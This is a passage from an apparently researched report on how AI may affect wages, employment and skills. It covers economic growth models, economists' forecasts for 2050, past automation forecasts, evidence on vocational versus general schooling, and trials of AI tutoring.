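Pascual Restrepo, who helped to develop the task model and sits on an Anthropic advisory council, has modelled what happens after that point. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, or *compute*, which includes the energy and machinery that physical work requires. The work may still be too expensive to automate.

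Restrepo divides work into *bottleneck* work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and *supplementary* work, which is useful but does not have to expand. His likely examples of bottleneck work are producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Hospitality, crafts, customer support and the work of judges might be supplementary.

As compute grows, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. One might expect people and machines to specialise in what each does relatively best, as trading countries do. But if people alone did one of the bottleneck tasks, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and sooner or later it would pay to use some compute there. When all work is automated, output is

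Y = A × (Q + Σ CEU × H).

Q is the total amount of compute, and A is the output that one more unit of it produces. H is the number of people with a particular skill. CEU, or compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replace one of them in the task that is hardest for a computer. Before AGI, people and machines make each other more productive. Afterwards, their contributions simply add up, and a person is worth the compute they save:

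wage = A × CEU.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 accountants, replacing one for an hour takes 5 units of compute, and each unit would produce $6 if used elsewhere. An accountant who does the work frees those 5 units and earns 5 × $6 = $30 an hour. Compute then grows a hundredfold.

| Units of compute | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $6,000 | $30 | 50% |
| 5,000 | $33,000 | $30 | 9% |
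| 50,000 | $303,000 | $30 | 1% |

Output rises fiftyfold, the wage stays the same and the labour share approaches zero. A better algorithm that could do an accountant's work with 3 units would cut the wage to $18.

This limit also applies to supplementary work. Firms may leave that work to people forever, but only because it pays less than the compute needed to replace them costs. If pay rose above the cost of that compute, firms would automate the work.

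Even if AGI already existed, the labour share of income could take decades to collapse. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second, and that the world's computers can perform about 10^21, a thousand times as many as in 2007. If there are 4 billion workers and replacing each takes 10^16 calculations a second, compute would have to grow 40,000-fold to match them and account for half of all income. That would take about 28 years if compute kept growing a thousandfold every 18 years, or about 40 years if replacing each worker took 10^18. Better algorithms could shorten either estimate.

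How wages change on the way to that point depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, firms automate tasks gradually, workers move to other tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is knowing how to automate, pay can jump. Someone with the last skill that AI lacks might earn $80 an hour because nothing else can supply it. When AI learns the skill, pay immediately drops to the cost of the compute needed to do the same work, perhaps $45, and then falls slowly to $30 as compute becomes more plentiful.

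### Whether workers gain from AGI

Restrepo shows that total wages end up higher than before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so employers in the rest of the economy have to pay them at least as much. The argument depends on labour and compute being the only scarce resources. If people also need land or minerals, workers in the zone would have to outbid AI companies for them.

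Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that this comparison starts from an economy with no automation at all. Workers today already benefit from machines that do some tasks and make the others more valuable, and moving from partial to full automation could make them worse off. In the table of wages above, workers earn 1 under complete automation, which is no less than they would earn without machines but less than half of the 2.25 they earned at the start. Restrepo's result therefore offers little reassurance to people working now.

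Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute can replace all work. Spectators, for example, watch athletes because they are human. Restrepo answers that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist as skilled as the world's best and available at any hour, and asks whether a patient would still insist on a person. His argument seems plausible for much of medicine but far less so for sport. His production function also assumes that people spend their money in the same proportions as they get richer, but in practice they spend a larger share on health care, education and entertainment. If they want humans to provide those services, the labour share may not fall to zero.

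Another objection concerns the supply of compute, which Restrepo takes as given. The yearly improvement in what a dollar buys in microprocessors fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, though chips designed for AI have kept improving for longer. Progress in algorithms has made up for much of this slowdown, doing as much for language models between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, in which people would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. If compute becomes expensive to expand, the transition would matter more to people alive today than the end state.

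### Which skills keep their value

A different assumption decides the answer in each model.

| Model | Skills that keep their value | Assumption that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Whatever the remaining weak links require | How fast machines take over the last essential tasks, and whether any always need people |
| Korinek and Suh | Those for the tasks most complex for machines | Whether there is a limit to that complexity, and whether investment keeps pace |
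| Restrepo | Those that take the most compute to copy | That compute can replace every kind of work at a finite cost |

Jones and Tonetti assume that, on average, firms first automate the tasks that take people the most labour. They base this on *Moravec's paradox*: machines tend to do well at things people find hard, such as chess, and badly at things people do without thinking, such as walking and seeing. If this holds, machines could be preparing tax returns long before they teach kindergarten, and years of study would be a poor guide to which skills last.

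Workers in Jones and Tonetti's model are identical and can move freely to the remaining tasks, so everyone shares the gains from weak links. In practice, an accountant who moved into child care would probably take a pay cut, because pay also depends on how many people can do the work, as in the expertise model.

Their rates of automation also suggest how often workers would have to learn something new. If machines take 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year, they will have taken 40% of today's human tasks after 30 years. At 4% a year, they will have taken 70%. Workers would then spend much of their careers on tasks they had to move into, even though overall wages keep rising.

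Retraining would still help individual workers after AGI. If an accountant whose work takes 5 units of compute to copy learned a skill that takes 8, their pay would rise from $30 to $48 an hour. It would stay there only until a better algorithm could do the new work with less compute.

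## Forecasts for 2050

The growth models calculate how pay would change if machines took over tasks at an assumed speed. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked four groups to estimate that speed for the United States: 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

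The survey took about eight hours on average, and only 121 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted took part. Most of the economists studied growth, technology or AI, only two came from the group of Nobel laureates and other famous economists, and about a third were based in North America. The researchers adjusted the economists' answers for experience and continent, but they could not adjust for any special interest in AI among those who agreed to take part.

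### Three scenarios for 2030

Participants estimated the chance that each of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030. The scenarios cover what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone uses it.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | Half of the jobs that take a person eight hours | Almost all jobs that take up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
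| Research | Good literature reviews, few new solutions | Quick but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of research in months or days |
| Robots and cars | Robots slowly load dishwashers in some homes | Robots work in any American home, and taxis drive themselves anywhere | Robots outdo most people at housework and plumbing in any home |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

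Economists therefore gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. The other groups' answers were similar.

### How many people would work

The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, was 62.6% in January 2025. The table gives each group's median forecast for 2050. The first column of figures is the overall forecast, which allows for every scenario.

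| Group | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 59.7% | 59.7% | 59.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 59.1% | 58.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 58.0% |

Labour force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had jobs. In the rapid scenario, economists expect only 6% unemployment, so most people without work would have stopped looking for it. Their median estimates of the 10th and 90th percentiles for participation in that scenario are 45.5% and 61.0%. The higher figure is close to today's rate, while the lower would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

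Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid scenario. They use the slow scenario to estimate the effect of ageing and other trends with little contribution from AI. Labour force participation is 4.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. With 270 million adults, that is a difference of about 11 million people, which they round down.

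The estimated fall in the workforce depends heavily on the baseline. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects labour force participation to average 62.1% in 2046–2050. Against that forecast, the workforce would have about 19 million fewer people in the rapid scenario. The economists' slow scenario is already three percentage points below the CBO's figure, so either they are more pessimistic about ageing and immigration or they expect even slow AI progress to push some people out. The 19 million also includes people who would leave by choice, since some economists expect AI to make people rich enough to prefer leisure.

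Economists still expect most households to be better off. Their median forecast for household income in 2050, after inflation, is about $93,000 overall and $100,000 in the rapid scenario, up from $80,610 in 2023. They expect labour's share of output to fall from 55% to 50% overall and to 45% in the rapid scenario. They forecast economic growth of 3.5% a year in the rapid scenario, far below the explosive growth in some simulations.

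### Why economists disagree

Two economists can give different forecasts because they disagree about AI progress or about the economy. Suppose both expect labour force participation of 55% if AI advances rapidly and 59% if it does not. If one gives rapid progress a 50% chance and the other 10%, their overall forecasts are 57% and 58.6%, and they differ only about AI progress. Another pair might agree that rapid progress has a 14% chance but disagree about the economy, with one expecting participation of 45% if it happens and the other 60%.

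To measure how much each kind of disagreement matters, Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios, fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers and split the total variance into four parts. The last column below gives each part as a standard deviation in percentage points of participation. The standard deviation of all the forecasts together is 6.7 points.

| Source of variation in economists' forecasts for 2050 | Share of variance | Points of participation |
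|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the effects of a given level of AI | 56.7% | 5.1 |
| Disagreement between economists about those effects | 39.7% | 4.2 |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about how fast AI will advance | 3.5% | 1.3 |
| Disagreement between economists about how fast AI will advance | 0.2% | 0.3 |

Disagreement about AI's progress has little effect on the forecasts, partly because half of the economists put the chance of rapid progress between about 7% and 20%. Rapid progress lowers the average forecast by only about 4 points, so raising its probability by 8 percentage points lowers the overall forecast by about 0.3 points.

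The result contradicts Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Two further comparisons support Karger and colleagues. Economists who thought rapid progress unusually likely forecast slightly higher participation in that scenario than the others did (56.0% against 54.3%). The 15 economists who expected rapid AI to bring growth of at least 5% a year by 2030 forecast participation of 46.6% in 2050, while the other 44 forecast 58.0%.

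The split probably overstates how much of the disagreement is about economics, though, because the researchers merged two scenarios and so counted disputes over whether AI progress will be slow or moderate as economic ones. Two people may also imagine different machines when they read the same description. Karger and colleagues think these differences matter little, since most of those who departed from the descriptions did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robots.

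### Which occupations grow and shrink

Economists were most confident that employment would grow between 2025 and 2030 in health care, personal care and personal services. They most often expected declines among general and keyboard clerks, other clerical staff, machine operators and assemblers. Their ranking of occupations barely changed when they imagined rapid AI progress. For 2050, they forecast only the labour force shares of broad occupational groups.

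| Group | 2025 | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care and service | 46.3% | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| Business and analytical | 20.4% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Skilled trade and industrial | 12.7% | 11.0% | 8.0% |

In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and bookkeeper, yet economists expect the share of office work to stay about the same. Their forecast could make sense if the tasks within office jobs are hard to separate, or if firms adopt AI slowly. Superforecasters expect the share to fall to 16%. Only the public expects the share of care and service work to shrink in that scenario, to 42%.

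Economists' views on which occupations will grow were almost uncorrelated with the occupations' AI exposure scores. The economists may know something that the scores leave out. Otherwise, either their views or the scores are a poor guide to employment.

### Policies

Participants also judged six policies. The last column gives economists' median estimate of each policy's effect on participation in 2030 if AI advances rapidly.

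| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Effect on participation, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $25,000 a year for retraining | 72% | 79% | +1 |
| Higher, longer unemployment benefits with wage insurance | 62% | 64% | 0 |
| About $120 billion a year of federal spending on AI | 56% | 45% | 0 |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | 37% | 48% | −2 |
| Tax on electricity used for AI | 31% | 55% | 0 |
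| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 14% | 57% | +2 |

A job guarantee would keep the most people in the workforce, but most economists oppose it because they expect the jobs to be unproductive. The policy they favour most, retraining, has a mixed record, and several of them doubted that people could retrain fast enough if AI advanced rapidly.

### The scenarios at the end of 2026

Less than a year after the survey closed, AI has overtaken parts of the slow scenario for 2030. AI agents can often do a day's programming work, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen more than sixteenfold since the month the survey opened. In the slow scenario, AI also rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, but during 2026 AI systems settled several long-open problems in mathematics.

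Robots have improved more slowly than AI that does mental work. No company runs driverless taxis that can go anywhere a person could drive, and no household robot can do the dishes in any given American home as fast as the homeowner. Since the scenarios cover both mental and physical work, a panel in 2030 could still call the outcome moderate even if AI outperforms most office workers.

The economists' 38.6% chance of slow progress now looks too high, and their 14% chance of rapid progress too low. Opinion may have been shifting while the survey was running. In February 2026 a separate panel answered a shorter version, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% for the median economist in the main survey. Differences between the two panels may explain some of the gap.

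The economists' forecast for 2050 would change little if they thought rapid AI progress was more likely. Weighting their figures for slow, moderate and rapid progress by the average probabilities they assign gives a labour force participation rate of 57.6%. Raising the probability of rapid progress to 50%, with 40% for moderate and 10% for slow, lowers the rate only to 56.2%. Someone who thinks AI will transform employment would have to disagree with the economists about the effects of capable AI, as well as about when it will arrive.

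US labour force participation has already fallen to 61.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). In less than two years, it has dropped by half as much as economists forecast for the five years to 2030. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labour force shrank by a million over the past year. But the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that net immigration is close to zero, which limits the supply of workers whatever AI does. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, doubts that the labour force is shrinking and notes that the share of prime-age people with jobs held steady at 80.7%. If AI were driving large numbers of people out of work, that share should be falling.

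### Official projections

Official forecasters expect less change than the economists do. The CBO projects that labour force participation in the late 2040s will be close to today's rate, which leaves almost no room for AI to push people out of work. It expects output for a given amount of labour and capital to grow by 1.1% a year in that period, while the economists expect 1.5%.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment by occupation, but only ten years ahead. In a 2025 article in its *Monthly Labor Review*, Bureau economists wrote that they expect new technology to change occupations gradually, as it has in the past, and that they adjust the projections where AI could do an occupation's main tasks. For 2023–2033 they projected 18% more software developers and 4% fewer insurance claims adjusters. This method works well if AI spreads like earlier technologies, but it would miss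 a sudden change.

AI researchers make far bolder forecasts about AI's capabilities. In a survey of 2,778 of them by Katja Grace and colleagues, cited by Karger and colleagues, the median estimate was that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047. The same researchers gave a median date of 2116 for when machines could fully automate every occupation. The two questions are nearly equivalent, so the gap of about 70 years shows how much a forecast can depend on whether people think about tasks or jobs.

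### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could, but in 1985 they could do very little of it. His forecast for employment was more accurate. He expected people to stay in work and more of them to have jobs dealing with others, and American employment did shift towards services.

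The best-known modern forecast is *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether 70 occupations could be fully automated, then trained a statistical model on those judgements to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. They classed a probability above 70% as high risk.

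Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected to Frey and Osborne's estimates in 2016, arguing that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% chance of automation, but in an international survey only 24% of these clerks worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. When Arntz and her colleagues scored individual workers by the tasks they reported, the share of Americans at high risk of automation fell to 9%.

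Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations by risk has held up better than their 47% estimate. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD, using later risk scores that build on Frey and Osborne's work, found that employment across 21 countries grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones between 2012 and 2019. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99% probability of automation, and accountants and auditors 94%. In the decade after their study, the number of telemarketers in the United States more than halved, while the number of accountants and auditors rose.

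Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could do, not how many jobs would disappear, so rising employment does not strictly refute them. Their judgement of which skills were safe is a bigger problem for anyone planning an education. They treated originality and artistic ability as obstacles to automation and gave developers of application software only about a 4% chance of being automated. But writing, illustration and programming were among the first uses of generative AI.

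### What the forecasts leave out

Hardly any of these forecasts cover the skills workers will need. A nurse who retrains twice between 2026 and 2050 counts the same in the participation rate and the share of care jobs as one who never retrains. These figures do not measure changes within occupations, which old job advertisements suggest accounted for most of the change in American work in the late twentieth century.

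The survey's closest question was about the share of working hours in which people use generative AI. Economists put it at 3.35% in 2024 and expect 40% by 2050, or 62% if AI advances rapidly. They therefore expect AI to affect the way people work far more than the number of people employed. But the forecast does not distinguish between a lawyer using AI to check a contract and an untrained assistant using it to draft one they could not have written without it.

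Some economists wrote that they expected people to leave the labour force because their skills had become obsolete, as well as because they had retired or grown richer. The survey did not collect separate estimates for these causes, so its results don't show how many of the 10 million would have stayed in work if they had been able to learn other skills.

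## What schools and universities can prepare people for

Forecasts of employment in 2050 hardly cover skills, but schools have to decide now what to teach. A twelve-year-old in 2026 will probably start work in the 2030s and could still be working in the 2070s. One basic choice is how to divide that child's schooling between general subjects, such as mathematics and languages, and vocational training for a particular occupation.

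### General and vocational schooling over a career

An apprentice learns skills an employer can use at once, but they may go out of date sooner than those from a general education. Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2015), in *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle*, looked for this trade-off in a mid-1990s survey that included a test of adults' literacy. They studied men aged 16 to 65 in eleven European countries where vocational schooling is common. They left out women because women's employment had changed too much between generations for a fair comparison of old and young.

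In their simplest estimate, the difference in employment between men with a general education and men with a vocational one was

gap = −6.9 + 0.21 × (age − 16) percentage points.

At 16, people with a general education were 6.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than people with a vocational education. They caught up at 49, and at 65 they were about 3.4 points more likely to have one. With literacy scores taken into account, they caught up at 54.

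The pattern was strongest in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, where many young people train as apprentices. It also appeared in a 2006 German survey of nearly 119,000 men, even within narrow groups of occupations. Excluding occupations in which most men often stand or carry heavy loads made little difference, so physical wear is unlikely to explain the pattern.

Later training may be part of the reason. In the year before the first survey, 37% of men with a general education had taken job-related training, compared with 30% of men with a vocational education, and in the apprenticeship countries the difference grew with age. General schooling may make later learning easier, or it may make people more adaptable even without further training. Hanushek and colleagues could not separate these two explanations.

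Vocational schooling can still be the better choice over a lifetime, because its earnings advantage comes early in a career. Hanushek and colleagues added up earnings from age 16, discounting them by 3% a year. Men with a general education earned 24% more over a lifetime in Germany and 6% more in Denmark, but in Switzerland men with a vocational education earned 8% more. The researchers suggest that skills become outdated more slowly in a slow-growing economy, though three countries are too few to test this. Swiss income per person grew by only 1.1% a year between 1970 and 2000, half the German rate.

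Older men with vocational training might also prefer to retire early. To rule this out, the researchers turned to Austrian workplaces that closed in the 1980s, where people lost their jobs whether or not they wanted to stop work. They compared 3,417 men who lost jobs with similar men who did not. Blue-collar workers under 50 were more successful at finding work again than white-collar workers of the same age, but those over 50 were less successful. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the Austrian records do not include education, so blue-collar work had to stand in for vocational training. Also, when the researchers measured the loss in absolute rather than relative terms, blue-collar and white-collar workers aged 50 to 55 fared equally.

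### Objections to the trade-off

A survey taken at one moment compares different people at different ages. A man of 60 in 1995 left school around 1950, when both kinds of schooling were different and took in different pupils. Hanushek and colleagues have to assume that he shows what will happen to a 25-year-old over the next 35 years. They used literacy scores and parents' education to check whether the mix of pupils in each track had changed, and found little sign that it had.

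Forster, Bol and van de Werfhorst's *Vocational Education and Employment over the Life Cycle* (2016) repeated the analysis with a 2012 survey of 22 countries that included women. People with a general education overtook those with vocational qualifications in employment even earlier, at 45 for men and 36 for women. But this reversal was no stronger in countries with large apprenticeship systems, and in the Netherlands and the Czech Republic people with vocational qualifications stayed ahead throughout their careers. As in the earlier data, people were surveyed only once.

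Studies that follow the same people over time find a weaker trade-off. Brunello and Rocco (2017), in *The Labor Market Effects of Academic and Vocational Education*, tracked Britons born in 1958 from age 23 to 55 and found the trade-off only in wages, and only for people with lower-level vocational qualifications. *Variation in employment inequality between workers with vocational and general education* (2026) uses over a million yearly observations from Australia, Germany, South Korea, Switzerland and the UK. It found late-career disadvantages mainly among people with vocational qualifications from higher education. Those whose vocational training ended at secondary level often had equal or better job prospects throughout their careers.

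A more basic difficulty is that teenagers who choose a vocational course differ from those who do not. In *Labor Market Returns to Vocational Secondary Education*, Silliman and Virtanen (2022) got round this by using admissions to Finnish schools. Oversubscribed schools set a cut-off, and applicants just above it closely resemble those just below it. Among people who had applied to both vocational and general tracks, they compared those whom the cut-off sent to one track with those it sent to the other.

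In the raw figures, Finns on the vocational track earned €4,000 a year less at 33 than those on the general track. But among applicants near the admission cut-off, the vocational track raised earnings at 33 by 6%, and those who took it were no more likely than those who didn't to work in jobs at risk of automation. Employment at 33 was nearly 20% lower among applicants who preferred the vocational track but failed to get in, according to VoxEU's summary of the study.

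Silliman and Virtanen expect the advantage of vocational education to last until retirement, but they observed nobody older than 33, and the reversal that Hanushek and colleagues describe comes much later. Silliman and Virtanen's result also concerns pupils in the middle of the ability range, and they warn that the vocational track might harm those with high grades who apply only to general schools. There is fairly good evidence that vocational skills lose some of their advantage with age, but it does not show that a sixteen-year-old who wants to be an electrician would do better at a general school.

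### How quickly technical degrees date

University degrees can be vocational too. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, describe computer science, engineering and business as highly skilled vocational education. They measured how fast the skills in American jobs change by comparing online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if at least 1,000 advertisements listed it in 2019 and it was absent or at least twenty times rarer in 2007.

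By 2019, about 29% of job advertisements asked for at least one new skill, even when compared with advertisements from the same employer for the same occupation. The figure was 47% in computing and mathematical jobs and under 20% in teaching, law and social work. Computing skills also disappeared fastest. In 2007, 16% of computing advertisements asked for a skill that employers had largely stopped requesting by 2019.

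In Deming and Noray's model, a worker's later pay is

pay = w × (H + a) × (1 − Δ),

where w is what employers pay for each unit of skill, H is the skill the worker starts with, a is what they learn on the job and Δ is the share that goes out of date. The table uses invented numbers for two careers, each starting with 100 units of skill.

| | Fast-changing career | Slow-changing career |
|---|---|---|
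| Pay for each unit of skill | $600 | $500 |
| Share of skill that goes out of date | 30% | 10% |
| Starting pay | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| Later pay for someone who learns 40 units | $58,800 | $63,000 |
| Later pay for someone who learns 80 units | $75,600 | $81,000 |

The fast-changing career pays more at first and less later. A quick learner has more to gain by switching than a slower learner ($5,400 against $4,200), because the quick learner would otherwise lose more of what they learn.

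American earnings data for 2009–2017 fit this model fairly well. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers, but 33% more by age 50. For business graduates, the premium fell from 38% to 20%. The relative earnings of life science and social science graduates rose with age. The share of computer science and engineering graduates working in those fields fell from 59% at age 26 to 41% at 50, and nearly all of those who left had become managers. Graduates with high scores on an aptitude test tended to leave technical jobs sooner, as the model predicts.

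Applicants who choose a degree based on recent graduates' pay see the technical premium at its highest. But the premium is still a third at age 50, so its decline does not make computer science a poor choice on this evidence. The data are again a snapshot of different generations, and engineers may move into management for reasons other than outdated skills. Deming and Noray found a similar pattern in the 1980s, when computers were changing technical jobs quickly and young technical workers were relatively well paid.

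A degree that teaches skills that date quickly is worth taking if it leads to a well-paid first job, but AI threatens that early advantage. American employers have cut back on hiring beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI, including programming. If that continues, these graduates could miss out on high starting pay and still find that their skills lose value later.

### Social skills and judgement

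The move into management fits two earlier findings by the economist David Deming. In 2017 he reported that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction had grown by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American workforce between 1980 and 2012, while jobs requiring a lot of mathematics but little interaction had shrunk by 3.3 points. In 2021 he found that the age at which Americans' earnings peak had risen from the late thirties to the mid-fifties. He attributed much of the change to growth in jobs that involve making decisions, where people keep improving with experience for longer.

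Both findings describe decades when software could not hold a conversation or plan a project. Tutoring is a useful test of whether they still hold, since a tutor mostly talks to one person and decides what to ask next. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the education company Eedi, describes a trial in which 165 pupils at five British secondary schools got help with mathematics through text chat. Pupils helped by Google's model solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those helped by human tutors alone. Human tutors checked the model's messages before sending them, so the trial tested the model as an aid to tutors more than as a replacement for them.

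In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors taught students live for the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school. Students learned about as much from AI as from human tutors. The two counted as equivalent if they differed by less than 0.25 standard deviations of students' gains, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for either side. Even so, AI can now also explain something patiently to one person.

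Acemoglu and colleagues give a different reason to value judgement. Firms can hand a task over completely only if the machine is almost never wrong, but a tool that informs an expert, such as a stethoscope, can be useful even if it makes many more mistakes. As long as AI makes errors that matter, someone has to recognise them. The argument weakens as errors become rarer, and it applies more to people who know enough to notice a mistake than to people whose main strength is social skill.

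The older evidence on social skills therefore supports teaching pupils to work with others, but it is weak evidence about how much employers will pay for conversation in the 2040s. Some social tasks seem harder to hand over to AI, such as taking responsibility for a decision or persuading a reluctant person to act. AI's early record in schools is relevant to persuasion.

### What pupils learn with AI

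*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics lessons, a teacher explained a topic, and pupils practised and then sat an exam without help. One group practised with textbooks and notes, and another with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. A third used the same model, but its prompt included the correct solutions and instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers.

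| Compared with pupils using textbooks | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Dolan (2026) reports that most pupils with the ordinary chatbot just asked it for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. They also believed they had learned as much as their classmates. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but pupils who copy a correct answer may learn no more than those who copy a wrong one.

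Later trials found gains. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors build their own AI tools for courses in applied science and technology. Some built coaches that answered questions with questions, and others had students interview simulated business managers. The trial included 7,200 students, and the researchers randomly chose which classes started at once and which waited a term. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile of the class to about the 61st. Given the margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice that, and the trial was too small to show which tools worked.

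Google tested a guided-learning version of its Gemini model in a trial of 1,763 pupils at 12 schools in Sierra Leone (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). After eight weeks, pupils who had it scored 0.258 standard deviations higher in mathematics than those who did not, and the strongest pupils gained most (The Context, *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT*, 2026).

The longest trial, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years and found the smallest gains. Pupils who were behind in mathematics used the practice website Khan Academy in their daily remedial sessions, with an AI tutor, Khanmigo, that gave hints but not answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what the website achieves without AI.

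Almost all the pupils had tried the tutor, but the typical pupil had messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Just 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy has since changed Khanmigo so that it starts by itself.

Human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, though it can cost several thousand dollars per pupil each year, compared with about $15 for the Tennessee programme. Part of what schools pay for may be a person whom pupils find awkward to ignore. But Oreopoulos and Low cite an American trial in which human tutors got children to use reading software more and their reading did not improve, so getting pupils to put in time is evidently not enough.

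More capable models may not improve learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. The trials suggest that pupils learn from AI when they have to reason for themselves before getting an answer, but the trials also differed in pupils' ages, countries and AI models.

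### How schools and students are changing

Anthropic has reported that many college students appear to use AI to get answers, according to FutureEd. This is the kind of use that did harm in Turkey. Universities can respond with supervised paper exams, which Li and colleagues used to measure learning. These exams show whether a student can work alone, but employers increasingly expect people to work with AI.

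Governments and international bodies have started to define what pupils should know about AI itself. In May 2025 the European Commission and the OECD published a draft framework for AI literacy in schools. It covers using AI and judging its output, creating things with it, deciding which work to give it, and understanding how people design it. The OECD also plans to test media and AI literacy in its 2029 survey of fifteen-year-olds. In universities the subject often gets little attention. In the trial by Li and colleagues, only 5 classes used their AI tools to teach AI literacy, while 25 used them to help students find their way around the course.

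Some countries have made it easier for adults to return to study. France and Singapore give workers accounts that pay for training, and more people are using Singapore's, according to the Center for American Progress' *6 things to know about vocational education*.

### Four proposals and what they assume

Most advice to schools about AI is a version of one of four proposals. The table considers each proposal under three possible futures. In the first, AI takes over some tasks and workers learn the rest as they go. In the second, the skills that most jobs require change every decade or so. In the third, employers want much less human work of any kind.

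| Proposal | What has to be true | If tasks change | If skills change wholesale | If demand for labour falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More general education | It makes later learning quicker | Small benefit | Large benefit if people retrain often | Little benefit to pay |
| More training for trades | Robots lag well behind software | Good start to a career | Good until the trade itself changes | Helps only while machines cannot do the work |
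| Teaching people to use AI | People still direct and check it | Useful, but particular tools date fast | Useful only alongside knowledge of a subject | Little benefit to pay |
| Shorter, repeated courses | Adults can return to study and find jobs afterwards | Useful | Necessary | Fails, because there are too few jobs |

The case for general education depends on how often people will have to retrain. Suppose an extra year of it costs a student $40,000 in lost pay and shortens each later year of retraining by three months, saving $10,000 each time. The extra year pays for itself if the worker retrains at least four times, which in a 40-year career means that expertise lasts eight years or less. If expertise lasts ten years, the worker retrains three times and ends up $10,000 worse off.

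Nobody has measured how much time general schooling saves in later training. The available evidence from school reforms is discouraging. According to VoxEU, pupils in the Netherlands and Sweden gained no benefit in the labour market from reforms that added general subjects to vocational courses. In the same account, a Romanian reform that moved many pupils from vocational to general schools suggested that general pupils had done better mainly because of differences between the pupils themselves, rather than their schooling. The pupils in these studies may have had no reason to retrain, so the studies do not show whether general schooling would help if everyone had to.

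Training for trades looks safest if robots improve slowly, and the Finnish results support it. The American Economic Association's account of that study notes that it is unclear how new technology will affect demand for the skills vocational schools teach. A plumber who is 18 in 2026 will be 42 in 2050, when economists expect a smaller share of Americans to work in skilled trades and industry than now. They expect care and service work to grow, so a vocational course in nursing or elder care may be a better choice than one in a trade. Pay would still depend on how many other people trained for the same work.

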